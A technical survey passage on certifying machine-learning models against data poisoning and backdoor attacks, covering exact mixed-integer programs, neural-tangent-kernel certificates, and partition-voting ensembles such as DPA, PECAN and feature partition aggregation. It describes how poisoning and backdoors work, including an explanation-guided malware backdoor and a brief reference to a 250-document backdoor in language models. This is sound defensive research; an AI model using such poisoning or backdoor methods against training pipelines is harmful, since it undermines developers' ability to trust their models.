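Sosnin and colleagues use three techniques to speed up the search. One tries to improve the solver's best attack so far by swapping a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retraining the model on many such variants in parallel on a GPU, and passing any better attack back to the solver. If nothing improves, it tries larger swaps. For label flips with a budget of about four or fewer, this search can cover every possible attack and so prove optimality by itself.

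The other two techniques tighten the dual bound. The limits on the test outputs matter most, because they accumulate looseness from every earlier step. Tightening them separately would take two extra programs per test input, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead solve two programs in total, which find the lowest and highest outputs of a single stand-in input restricted to the hull of the test set. These limits are valid for every test input.

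The last technique is for attackers who replace examples. In the basic program, every example might become any point in the allowed region, so every example has loose bounds, even those the attacker leaves alone. The revised program keeps the original examples unaltered and adds n extra ones for the attacker's data, so only the extra examples have loose bounds. Switches control which original gradients drop out of the average and which extra gradients replace them.

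### Experiments

All the experiments use a single linear layer, so the models are linear classifiers or linear regressions. Each run had one hour and eight processor threads.

| Data | Training / test points | Model inputs | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 80 / 20 | 4 | Replaces up to 8 examples | Used to compare solver techniques |
| Diabetes | 320 / 89 | 10 | Shifts up to 50 labels by up to 0.5 | Optimal attack makes the training loss oscillate |
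| Halfmoons | 100 / 40 | 9 | Flips labels | Optimality proved for up to 5 flips |

On Iris, the model trained for 16 updates, made up of four passes in batches of 20. Applying bound tightening to the test outputs narrowed their limits significantly, and the extra-example formulation narrowed them further. Both made the dual bound fall faster but hardly helped the solver find attacks. Adding the local search produced strong attacks quickly and substantially reduced the time to prove optimality.

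The Diabetes task is to predict a measure of disease progression. In this task, the attacker tries to keep the training loss high throughout training rather than to cause test errors. The optimal attack prevents stable convergence, but it has a large budget of 50 poisoned labels out of 320, and the result does not certify any prediction.

Halfmoons is the same kind of artificial task as Two-Moons. Sosnin and colleagues expand its two coordinates into nine polynomial features before training because no straight line separates the two classes. Flipping a few labels moved the decision boundary a long way. For 6 or more flips, the solver ran out of time, so the certificate is the dual bound it had reached, which is sound but may be loose. Sosnin and colleagues explain that larger budgets make the relaxed problems weaker.

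Five flips is only slightly too many to check by brute force. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip exactly four of 100 labels and about 75 million ways to flip five, and a linear model with nine inputs trains very quickly. The program is more useful when the attacker can alter inputs or replace examples, because there would be infinitely many datasets to check.

Sosnin and colleagues attribute the 0% scores of FullCert, AGT and MIBP-Cert in these settings to smaller datasets than in earlier work, which give each poisoned example more influence. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because MIBP-Cert certified every test point on a two-species Iris task at ε = 0.1, against an attacker who could only shift the inputs slightly. The attackers here are much stronger. AGT's budget per batch is another likely cause. With n = 8 and batches of 20, its bounds on Iris cover 8 replacements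 in every batch, or up to 32 of the 80 examples, while the exact program allows 8 in total. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes AGT's guarantees as vacuous after a few training iterations, especially with many classes.

Sosnin and colleagues also argue that, even if the solver stops early, their bound can't be worse than the one from the relaxation that supplied the limits on the unknowns, because their program starts from those limits and adds constraints.

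### The joint case

Sosnin and colleagues tested poisoning only, but letting the test inputs vary as well would make the certificates joint.

In the one-weight model, the program would then certify test shifts up to the true limit of 0.259 at either step size, whereas MIBP-Cert's box certifies them only up to 0.048 with steps of size 1.5.

For a single linear layer, the extension seems to add little computation. If every feature of a test input can move by up to ε′, the attacker can lower the output by up to ε′ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This amount is the same for every test input, so the program needs only one extra switch per weight, for its sign. On Iris, this adds 4 switches to the existing 500. Halfmoons would be harder because a small change to the original point changes all nine polynomial features in linked ways. In a network with hidden layers, each test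 input would need its own unknowns.

### Why exactness is expensive

Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example near a given input is NP-complete. An exact joint certificate with a poisoning budget of zero answers the same question, so no polynomial-time method can give exact joint certificates for ReLU networks unless P = NP.

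In the MIBP-Cert paper, Lorenz and colleagues make the stronger claim that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and give this as their reason for using approximations. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP procedure could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP problem in one step. Most researchers believe that it is strictly larger than NP. The theorem they cite, also by Marro and Lombardi, is about a different problem, deciding whether a ReLU network has any parameters that make it robust on a given input. That problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete because it nests a check that every nearby input keeps its class inside a search for parameters.

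Certifying a fixed training procedure involves only one layer of optimization, because the attacker chooses both the poisoned data and the test input, and the question is whether any such pair succeeds. A proposed pair can be checked by training the model once and running it. If all numbers have a fixed precision, finding a joint attack is therefore in NP, like finding an adversarial example. Finding a dataset that pushes a given parameter above a given value is also in NP, so the theorem does not support the claim about trained parameters. The joint problem is harder in practice mainly because the program is much larger. The second layer would return if a developer searched for a random seed that makes a prediction safe against every allowed poisoning.

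Exact robustness can be hard to compute for linear classifiers too. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips training labels without knowing the training procedure. The quantity of interest is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives one test point the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

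The proof translates the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, into a label-flipping problem. Each point becomes a negative training example with its own feature set to 1. Each link becomes a positive example with the features of its two ends and one feature shared by all links. The test input has only the shared feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative, so the shared weight has to be negative. A link's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight. This contradicts that end's negative label, so the attacker has to flip that label. For a triangle, this takes two flips.

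The published proof works only for classifiers without a constant term, although the paper allows one. For example, if all weights are 1 and the constant is −2, the triangle needs no flips, because the points score −1, the links score 1 and the test input scores −1. The theorem still holds, because adding more copies of an all-zero positive example than the attacker can flip forces the constant to be at least 0, which fixes the proof.

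This result does not carry over directly to the program of Sosnin and colleagues, because that program assumes a known training procedure, and knowing the procedure can make the problem easy. In linear regression with squared loss, for example, if the attacker can change only labels, every update is linear in the labels. The final output for a test input is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the labels, like 0.75y in the one-weight model, and the worst attack shifts the n labels with the largest weights. The hinge loss breaks this linearity, because whether an example still contributes to the gradient depends on the labels that training has already used. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed that this dependence disappears with strong enough regularization, and used this to compute exact certificates against label flips in polynomial time for very wide networks.

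## Certificates for very wide networks from the neural tangent kernel

A program that represents every training step grows with the number of steps. Very wide networks avoid this growth because training one amounts to solving a single, well-understood optimization problem. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) used this fact to build the certifier QPCert in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They define a backdoor attack as any joint change to the training data and the test input, so their backdoor certificates are joint certificates.

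### From a wide network to a support vector machine

When gradient descent takes a small step on training example j, the output for another input i also moves. The size of this move is proportional to

K(i, j) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. K is large if the same parameters affect both outputs, so it works as a measure of similarity between the two inputs.

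In an ordinary network, K changes during training because the gradients depend on the parameters. In a very wide network, each parameter has to move only a little to fit the data, so K hardly changes. At infinite width, K stays fixed and equals its average over all random starting parameters. This fixed function is the neural tangent kernel, and we can use a formula to compute it for any two inputs without building the network. In the one-weight model, the gradient of w·x with respect to w is x, so the kernel is x·x′.

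Gosch and colleagues consider two classes with labels +1 and −1, the hinge loss, and a penalty on large weights in the output layer. Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that training an infinitely wide network in this way gives the same classifier as a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that has no layers. Its output for a test input t is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

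f(xₜ) = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · K(t, i)

The influence λᵢ of example i lies between 0 and a constant C, which sets how heavily training punishes errors compared with large weights. Three conditions determine the influences:

- If yᵢ·f(xᵢ) is above 1, the model already gets example i right with room to spare, and λᵢ = 0.
- If yᵢ·f(xᵢ) is below 1, λᵢ = C.
- If yᵢ·f(xᵢ) is exactly 1, λᵢ can be anywhere from 0 to C.

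A kernel certificate does not involve a step size, batch order or random seed. It covers the infinitely wide network for any seed, provided that training runs to convergence, whereas FullCert, AGT and MIBP-Cert each certify one training run with one seed.

### Two levels become one

The attacker's problem has two levels. On the outer level, the attacker chooses altered data to push the test output as far as possible toward the wrong class. On the inner level, training finds the optimal influences for those data. Two-level problems are hard in general, even when both levels are linear.

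In this case the inner problem is convex, so the three conditions hold exactly when the influences are optimal. Gosch and colleagues therefore replace the inner problem with these conditions without approximation. Two switches per training example indicate which condition applies, so m labelled examples need 2m switches, regardless of training length or network width. For 80 examples, that is 160 switches, compared with 500 in the exact program for ordinary gradient descent.

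The switch constraints again need limits, and limits that are too tight would exclude real attacks and make the certificate false. Checking such limits is usually as hard as solving the two-level problem itself. Gosch and colleagues derive safe limits from the range of each kernel entry and the cap C.

Products of an influence and a kernel entry remain, since altered data change the kernel. The program replaces each product λⱼ·K(i, j) with one unknown Z(i, j) and requires

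λⱼ · (lowest K(i, j)) ≤ Z(i, j) ≤ λⱼ · (highest K(i, j))

The problem is now a mixed-integer linear program. The sign of the test output is set so that the clean prediction counts as positive. If the lowest possible output is above zero, the prediction is certified.

### How altered features enter the kernel

The features affect the kernel only through inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. If the attacker can move every feature by up to ε, such a product can rise by at most

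ε·‖xⱼ‖₁ + ε·‖xᵢ‖₁ + d·ε²

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features and d is their number. The first term applies if the attacker can alter example i, the second if the attacker can alter j, and the third, the product of the two changes, only if both are open to attack. The limit on how far the product can fall has the same form.

In a poisoning-only certificate, the test input is fixed, so its similarity to training example j varies only because j may be poisoned. A backdoor certificate also allows the test input to be perturbed, which widens only the ranges of the kernel entries in the test input's row. The joint certificate therefore needs no additional unknowns, unlike the exact program for gradient descent.

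The backdoor certificate covers any change of up to ε in each feature of the untrusted training examples, combined with any change of up to the same ε in each feature of the test input. It does not cover changes to labels. Gosch and colleagues also derive limits for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms.

The developer has to specify in advance which examples are untrusted, and the certificate assumes that the attacker may alter all of them. Under AGT's budget, by contrast, the attacker can choose any n examples in each batch. A certificate for an untrusted 10% of the data does not cover an attacker who alters a different 10%. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be overly pessimistic if most of the data are unverified but the attacker controls only a few examples.

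### Where the looseness comes from

The certificate is loose because it lets each kernel entry vary separately, although a single set of altered features determines them all. The linear constraints on Z add no further looseness, because any allowed value of Z corresponds to some kernel entry within its range.

To illustrate this effect, suppose the one-weight model is an SVM trained with C = 2 on the single example x = 1, y = 1. The attacker, who previously changed the label, can now change the feature by up to 0.1. Training on a feature x̃ gives the weight 1/x̃, so the clean weight is 1. The test input is x = 1.

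| Lowest output | Poisoning only | Poisoning and test change |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| Computed by the program | 0.744 | 0.653 |

In the poisoning-only case, the program uses x̃ = 1.1 for the similarity of the training example to itself and x̃ = 0.9 for its similarity to the test input, although x̃ can have only one value in any single dataset.

An SVM predicts by the sign of the output, so all four numbers are safe, but a second problem appears at larger radii. The prediction actually stays the same for any ε below 1, whether or not the test point changes. The program certifies the poisoning-only case up to 1, but the joint case only up to 0.414, because the formula above allows the product of the two features to fall to 1 − 2ε − ε², while its true minimum is (1 − ε)². For ℓ∞ changes, taking the worst case of each feature separately would give the true minimum of every inner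 product with little extra computation.

Gosch and colleagues prove that their kernel limits are tight in the worst case for networks with linear activations, meaning that some inputs reach them, though the example above does not. The limits are looser for ReLU networks. The printed ReLU procedure also swaps the smallest and largest values of one squared term when an inner product is mostly negative. This is probably a misprint, since it would make the limits too narrow and the certificates unreliable.

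### Networks of finite width

The certificate is deterministic for an infinitely wide network, or when the SVM itself is the classifier. The outputs of a real network, which has a finite width h, differ from the SVM's by an amount of order ln h/√h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. This expression is 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and 0.036 at a width of 100,000, but the difference also depends on an unspecified constant factor, so a developer can't use the expression to tell whether a particular network is wide enough.

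Sosnin and colleagues say that the kernel approximation may make guarantees incomplete at finite width. It can also make them unsound. If the program finds a lowest output of 0.01 and the real network's output differs from the SVM's by 0.05, the prediction may flip despite the certificate. A sound certificate for the real network would have to subtract the approximation error from the lowest output, and would still hold only with high probability. Gosch and colleagues argue that such a guarantee is preferable to randomized certificates, where the certification procedure itself relies on random sampling. That is fair, but their experiments evaluate the SVM, not a trained finite-width network, so they don't measure the approximation error.

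### Experiments on graphs

The number of switches grows with the number of labelled examples, so QPCert suits tasks with few labels. Gosch and colleagues chose graph tasks, in which the examples are nodes joined by links. In the citation graph Cora-ML, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. A graph neural network (GNN) averages each node's features with those of its neighbors before applying its weights.

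This averaging lets a poisoner influence more nodes. SGC, the simplest GNN tested, has linear activations. With one hidden layer, its kernel is an inner product of features averaged twice over neighbors, so a poisoned node affects every node within two links. An attacker can therefore do harm by altering unlabeled nodes. The certificates assume that the links are clean.

The experiments compare several GNNs with a plain network that ignores the links. They use four datasets:

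- A synthetic graph has 200 nodes, 80 of them labelled. Here ε is a fraction of the distance between the two class averages in each feature.
- Cora-MLb consists of the two largest classes of Cora-ML. It has 1,235 nodes, 20 of them labelled, and 384 features per node.
- WikiCSb has two classes, 4,660 nodes and 72,806 links.
- The full Cora-ML has seven classes, with 20 labelled nodes in each.

Gosch and colleagues plot certified accuracy against ε and judge the GNNs by whether they beat the plain network. The table shows the results when the untrusted nodes are a random sample of the unlabelled ones:

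| Data | Untrusted share | Poisoning only | Poisoning and test change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 20% | GNNs ahead until ε is about 0.2 | GNNs clearly ahead |
| Cora-MLb | 10% | Similar to the synthetic graph | GNNs clearly ahead |
| WikiCSb | 2% | GNNs ahead at small ε, then a steep fall | GNNs ahead |
| Cora-ML | 5% | Only SGC ahead | Not reported |

The plain network never trains on unlabelled nodes, so this kind of poisoning cannot affect it. It loses a little accuracy in the poisoning-only column only because some test nodes are among the altered ones. In the last column, the plain network is attacked only by evasion, while the GNNs are also poisoned and still do better, probably because averaging dilutes a change to the test node. A node in Cora-MLb has about four neighbors, so its own features make up about a fifth of the first average.

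The same averaging explains the steep fall on WikiCSb, where nodes have 31 neighbors on average. With 2% of nodes untrusted, a node with 31 neighbors has a nearly 50% chance of being linked to at least one of them. On synthetic graphs, adding links raised a GNN's certified accuracy for ε below 0.05 and lowered it significantly for strong perturbations.

When the attacker could alter labelled nodes instead, the GNNs again did better in both the poisoning-only and the joint setting. On Cora-MLb, QPCert still certified some predictions when all 20 labelled nodes were untrusted. A method that assumes the attacker can replace untrusted examples completely could certify nothing in that case.

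The accuracies in the two columns differ partly because the training setups differ, so the gap does not measure only the accuracy lost to the joint guarantee. In the poisoning-only runs, the test nodes were part of the graph during training, while in the joint runs Gosch and colleagues removed each test node before training and added it back afterwards.

To measure how loose their certificates were, Gosch and colleagues attacked the SVM with a gradient method that differentiates through the training problem. The gap between certificates and attacks was narrow at small radii and widened at larger ones. Gosch and colleagues also suspect that SGC looks so robust partly because its kernel bounds are tighter, which makes comparisons between architectures uncertain.

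Certifying one node took a few seconds to a minute on one processor for the synthetic graph and Cora-MLb. On the full Cora-ML, it took between a minute and ten hours on two processors, and the certified radii were smaller than with two classes.

### Label flips and altered links

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) turns the same program into a certificate against flipped labels, which can be exact because labels do not enter the kernel. With one of the 20 labels in Cora-MLb flipped, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust GNN and 22.7% for the plain network. With four labels flipped, no prediction could be certified individually, but a certificate for the whole test set still guaranteed more than 40% of the GNNs' predictions.

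Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, point out that the exact label program handles at most 100 to 200 training labels. They replace the kernel with a vote among many GNNs, each trained on a separate part of the labels, the links or both. They fill the gaps in each part with labels and links that the models predict. Their joint certificate covers flipped labels and altered links together, but not poisoning combined with a changed test input.

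## PECAN: voting over partitions of the training data

The methods so far bound what poisoning can do to a single model. Voting among many models makes that calculation unnecessary. If each training example goes to only one model, an attacker who alters a few examples can corrupt only a few models, and it doesn't matter how badly. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used this idea to certify predictions against poisoning. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) added an ordinary evasion certifier, so the certificate covers both poisoning and adversarial examples.

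### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. An example's part depends only on the example itself, so adding, removing or reordering other examples never moves it. Gosch and colleagues similarly assign the links of a graph to parts by hashing the features of the two nodes that each link joins.

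The developer trains one model on each part of the training data. The ensemble then predicts the class with the most votes, breaking ties in favor of the class with the lower number.

Suppose the leading class has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂. Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from the leader to the rival, which narrows the gap by 2. The rival cannot win after r insertions and deletions if

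r ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certified number is the largest whole r that satisfies this for every rival. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may hash to a different part.

The bound holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and aims each poisoned example at a different part. But the untouched parts must produce exactly the same models with and without the attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, so that the models make less similar mistakes.

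This certificate has several advantages over the parameter bounds of AGT. The budget covers the whole dataset instead of each batch, and it doesn't shrink as training gets longer. The attacker may also insert new examples, which AGT's fixed batches do not allow for. The price is that each model sees little data:

| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions and deletions certified for half the test images |
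|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, even if all the models agree, so a large budget needs many models. On MNIST, the vote compensates well for the weakness of the individual models. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models raises this limit fivefold but reduces the number of inputs certified, because the models disagree too much.

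DPA's certificates are loose because it assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. For flipped labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this looseness by certifying partition ensembles exactly.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives another refinement, in which each example trains several models. The method splits the data into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. A poisoned example can now affect d models, but the certificate can use how those models vote. Suppose d = 32, and of the 32 models that use an example, 20 vote for the leader, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes. Corrupting all 32 can narrow the gap by at most 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 votes, compared with 64 under the DPA bound.

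With d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. But it needs d times as many models, or 38,400 instead of 1,200 for the MNIST result.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much certified accuracy understates an ensemble's accuracy when the attacker must choose one poisoned dataset for all test points. With a single insertion or deletion, the gap was zero on MNIST and at most 0.96 points on CIFAR-10. They did this only for one poisoned example because it takes a lot of computation, and the gap may be wider for larger budgets.

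### Adding a certifier for the test input

DPA's certificate holds for a fixed test input. If the attacker can also add a trigger, models trained on clean parts may change their votes too. PECAN handles this by running an evasion certifier on each of the n models. For each model, the certifier either proves that the vote is the same for every allowed version of the test input or fails to prove it. PECAN then counts three numbers:

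- N₁ is the number of certified votes for the leading class.
- N₂ is the number of certified votes for the rival.
- N₃ is the number of uncertified votes, whichever class they are for.

The certified number of insertions and deletions is the largest whole r with

r ≤ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2

If the right-hand side is negative, PECAN gives no certificate. If r = 0, it proves robustness to evasion but not to any poisoning.

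To prove that this is jointly sound, take any dataset within r insertions and deletions of the original, and any allowed test input x′. Each model then belongs to one of three groups:

1. The certifier failed on the model. The attacker may be able to change its vote with the trigger alone, so the proof gives all N₃ of these votes to the rival.
2. The certifier succeeded, but the attacker changed the model's part of the data. There are at most r such models, and the proof gives their votes to the rival as well.
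3. The certifier succeeded and the part is unchanged. Training is deterministic, so the poisoned run produces exactly the same model as the clean run. The certifier has proved that this model gives x′ the same class as x, so the vote stands.

The leader therefore keeps at least N₁ − r votes, and the rival gets at most N₂ + r + N₃. The leader wins if N₁ − r ≥ N₂ + r + N₃ + t, which is the condition above.

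As described earlier, separate certificates fail because of the product of the weight change and the input change. PECAN doesn't need to bound that product for any model. If the attacker has changed a model's weights, PECAN assumes the attacker controls that model's vote, so the model's response to the trigger doesn't matter. If the weights are unchanged, the product is zero and an evasion certificate is enough.

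The published version of this proof has a gap when there are three or more classes. Zhang and colleagues define N₂ as the certified votes of the runner-up, the class with the second-highest total, and assert that no other class could do better. Suppose the leader has 10 certified votes, the runner-up has 4 uncertified votes and a third class has 3 certified votes, and the leader wins ties. The printed formula gives r = (10 − 0 − 4)/2 = 3. But an attacker who poisons 3 of the leader's parts can switch those 3 models and the 4 uncertified ones to the third class, which then has 10 votes to the leader's 7. The formula should use whichever rival gives the smallest r, here the third class with r = 1. The malware results below are unaffected because they have only two classes. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results may be slightly too high if the code follows the printed formula.

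### A vote among 50 models

Suppose 50 models cast 35 certified votes for the leader and 5 for the only rival, and the certifier fails on the other 10. The difference N₁ − N₂ − N₃ is 20. With 9 poisoned parts, the leader still has at least 26 votes and the rival at most 24. With 10, the vote could be 25 to 25, so r = 9 if the rival wins ties.

How much the guarantee shrinks when it also covers a trigger depends on how the 10 uncertified models vote on the clean input. If they all vote for the leader, the poisoning-only count is 45 to 5, and the leader still wins with up to 19 poisoned parts. Covering the trigger lowers this guarantee to 9, a loss of one part for each uncertified vote for the leader. If the 10 vote for the rival instead, the poisoning-only count is 35 to 15, and the guarantee is 9 with or without a trigger.

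A value of r = 9 covers nine inserted or deleted examples but only four altered ones, because altering one example may affect two parts.

PECAN can give a strong certificate for the one-weight model. If ten slightly different examples, all very close to x = 1 and y = 1, each land in their own part, the ten resulting models each take two steps of size 0.5, end near w = 0.75 and withstand test shifts of up to about 0.333. If the attacker then replaces one example with any other, at most two models change, so the vote is at least 8 to 2. PECAN therefore certifies shifts of up to about 0.333 against one arbitrary replacement, while AGT reached only 0.13 with the best of the three clipping levels tried earlier. The comparison favors PECAN because one example is enough to train this model.

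The certificate can still be quite loose. The evasion certifier may fail to certify a model that is robust. It also considers the worst trigger for each model separately, whereas a real attacker has to find one altered input that fools many models at once. Like DPA, PECAN also assumes that one poisoned example can change a model's vote to any class.

### Certified accuracy against one-feature triggers

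Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset that describes each program with 2,351 features. They trained four-layer fully connected networks with CROWN-IBP, which makes networks easier to certify by including the certifier's bounds in the loss. They also used CROWN-IBP to certify the votes. In the main runs, the attacker could change one feature of the test input by any amount.

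The table shows the number of models and what each setting requires. Its fifth column gives the largest number of altered training examples a certificate could cover if every model agreed and every vote were certified, which is a quarter of the number of models.

| Data | Training examples | Models | Examples per model | Ceiling on altered examples | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
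| MNIST | 60,000 | 600 | 100 | 150 (0.25%) | 5.0 hours |
| | | 1,200 | 50 | 300 (0.5%) | 5.9 hours |
| | | 3,000 | 20 | 750 (1.25%) | 10.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 12 (0.024%) | 0.6 hours |
| | | 100 | 500 | 25 (0.05%) | 0.6 hours |
| EMBER | 600,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 50 (0.008%) | 1.3 hours |
| | | 400 | 1,500 | 100 (0.017%) | 0.6 hours |

The 400 EMBER models took less time than the 200 because they trained for half as many passes.

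The baseline was *BagFlip*, an earlier randomized certificate by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni. On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy at every poisoning level, with similar accuracy on clean data. BagFlip needs random noise in the training data, and these datasets tolerate little of it.

On MNIST, PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip when the share of poisoned images was up to 0.23% with 600 models, 0.39% with 1,200 and 0.63% with 3,000. The 0.23% figure is close to the 600-model ceiling of 0.25%. BagFlip still certified some images between 0.98% and 1.63% poisoning, where PECAN certified none.

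Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the threat models. BagFlip's attacker can only alter existing images, while PECAN's can also insert and delete them, so PECAN has to count every altered image twice. If the attacker can't insert or delete images, a developer could assign each image to a part by something the attacker can't change, such as a file number. Each altered image would then affect only one part, and the ceiling would double.

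PECAN also certifies against triggers that change every pixel slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested convolutional networks with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and found certified accuracy similar to that for one-feature triggers. The MNIST limit is 1,000 times FullCert's test-time radius on handwritten 1s and 7s. PECAN has an advantage here because its networks are trained specifically for certification. It also analyzes them with fixed weights, so poisoning doesn't loosen the bounds on their outputs.

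### Tests against a malware backdoor

Zhang and colleagues also attacked PECAN with the explanation-guided backdoor attack (XBA). XBA picks the features that matter most to a malware classifier and sets them to chosen values in some harmless training programs, without changing the labels. The classifier learns to treat these values as signs of a harmless program, and the attacker then sets the same values in malware. The attack altered 600 programs, or 0.1% of the training set.

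PECAN and DPA each used 3,000 models, with 200 programs per model. A prediction counted as certified only if the guarantee covered 600 altered programs. That allows for up to 1,200 affected parts, so at least 2,700 of the 3,000 models had to give the same answer, and in PECAN's case their votes also had to be certified. The table shows results on malware that carries the trigger:

| Features in the trigger | Undefended model: wrong | DPA: certified but wrong | PECAN: certified but wrong | PECAN: certified and correct | PECAN: no certificate |
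|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 25.2% | 3.8% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 33.9% | 3.4% | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 33.9% | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for the three-feature trigger, 66.4% for the undefended model and 1.2% for PECAN.

DPA's guarantee held even where it made errors. The poisoning was within the certified budget, so DPA would have given the same triggered program the same wrong answer if the training data had been clean. Changing one to three features is therefore enough to fool the DPA ensemble without any poisoning. Similarly, PECAN's certified errors are programs that its ensemble would misclassify with clean data and no trigger. They are ordinary mistakes, although the paper counts them toward the "attack success rate".

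PECAN's low error rate comes largely from abstaining. For the three-feature trigger, it certified less than a third of the malware. On an ordinary test set without triggers, only 42.4% of its predictions were both certified and correct, while the undefended model classified 98.4% correctly. Abstaining this often may be acceptable if an analyst can examine the uncertified programs, but not if programs must be classified without human review.

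When Zhang and colleagues dropped the certification step so that PECAN always gave a prediction, it misclassified 25.5% of the triggered malware. The best of five defenses without guarantees, Isolation Forest, misclassified 36.3%. Isolation Forest removes unusual training examples. It discarded 73,961 programs, including only 146 of the 600 poisoned ones.

### What the developer gives up

The certificate applies only to the vote of a specially trained ensemble, so a developer can't use it to judge how far to trust an ordinary model they already have.

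Training the ensemble need not take much compute, since each training example goes to only one model. DPA's MNIST models took about 20 seconds each to train, and a developer can train many in parallel. Prediction is a bigger burden, because every test input needs n forward passes and n evasion certificates. Computing the certified radius from the vote counts then takes almost no time, whereas BagFlip needed eight hours to prepare a lookup table for MNIST.

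The certifier also limits the size of the models. CROWN-IBP fails more often on deeper and more complex networks, so Zhang and colleagues used simple ones. Tighter certifiers exist, but one of them, αβ-CROWN, needed 42 minutes to certify a single TinyImageNet image for 100 ResNets. Sharing intermediate results among the models could reduce this time, though Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

The shortage of data per model is harder to fix. Levine and Feizi eased it for attacks that only flip labels. Because such an attacker can't alter the images, every model can learn general features from all of them and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a single model from 23.2% to 75.8%, and for half the test images the ensemble withstood 392 flipped labels. But an attacker who can alter images could corrupt the shared features and affect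 every model at once, so this method can't be used against the backdoors PECAN is meant to stop.

Larger datasets would give each model more to learn from, but the number of models has to grow with the number of poisoned examples. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, the leading answer would have to be ahead by at least 500 certified votes. So a developer would have to train at least 500 language models, each on about a 500th of the text, and certify their answers against the trigger phrase.

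## Feature partition aggregation: voting over partitions of the features

PECAN divides the training examples among the models in its ensemble, so a trigger in the test input reaches every model and each vote needs an evasion certifier. Feature partition aggregation (FPA) removes that need by dividing the features instead. Each model trains on its own group of features from every training example and uses the same group to classify a test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) introduced FPA in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024.

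### One budget for training and test changes

The attacker chooses up to r features and may set them to any values in every training example and in the test input. In the basic version, the attacker cannot change the training labels. The guarantee holds whenever the attacker alters at most r different features across the training data and the test input combined, counting a feature altered in both only once.

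If the attacker alters none of a model's features, the model trains on the same columns as before and, because the developer fixes the random seed, ends with the same parameters. It also receives the same part of the test input, so its vote can't change. Each feature belongs to only one model, so altering r features changes at most r votes. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, with features in place of examples, the leading class still wins if r is at most half its lead over the runner-up, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up wins ties.

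The same r holds for poisoning alone, for evasion alone and for both together. The backdoor built on a dormant second feature, which separate certificates miss, shows why. Under FPA the poisoner and the evader change the same column, so they affect the same model and can change only one vote. If the attacker instead poisons one column and alters a different one in the test input, two votes may change, but no model multiplies one change by the other if the columns are in different groups.

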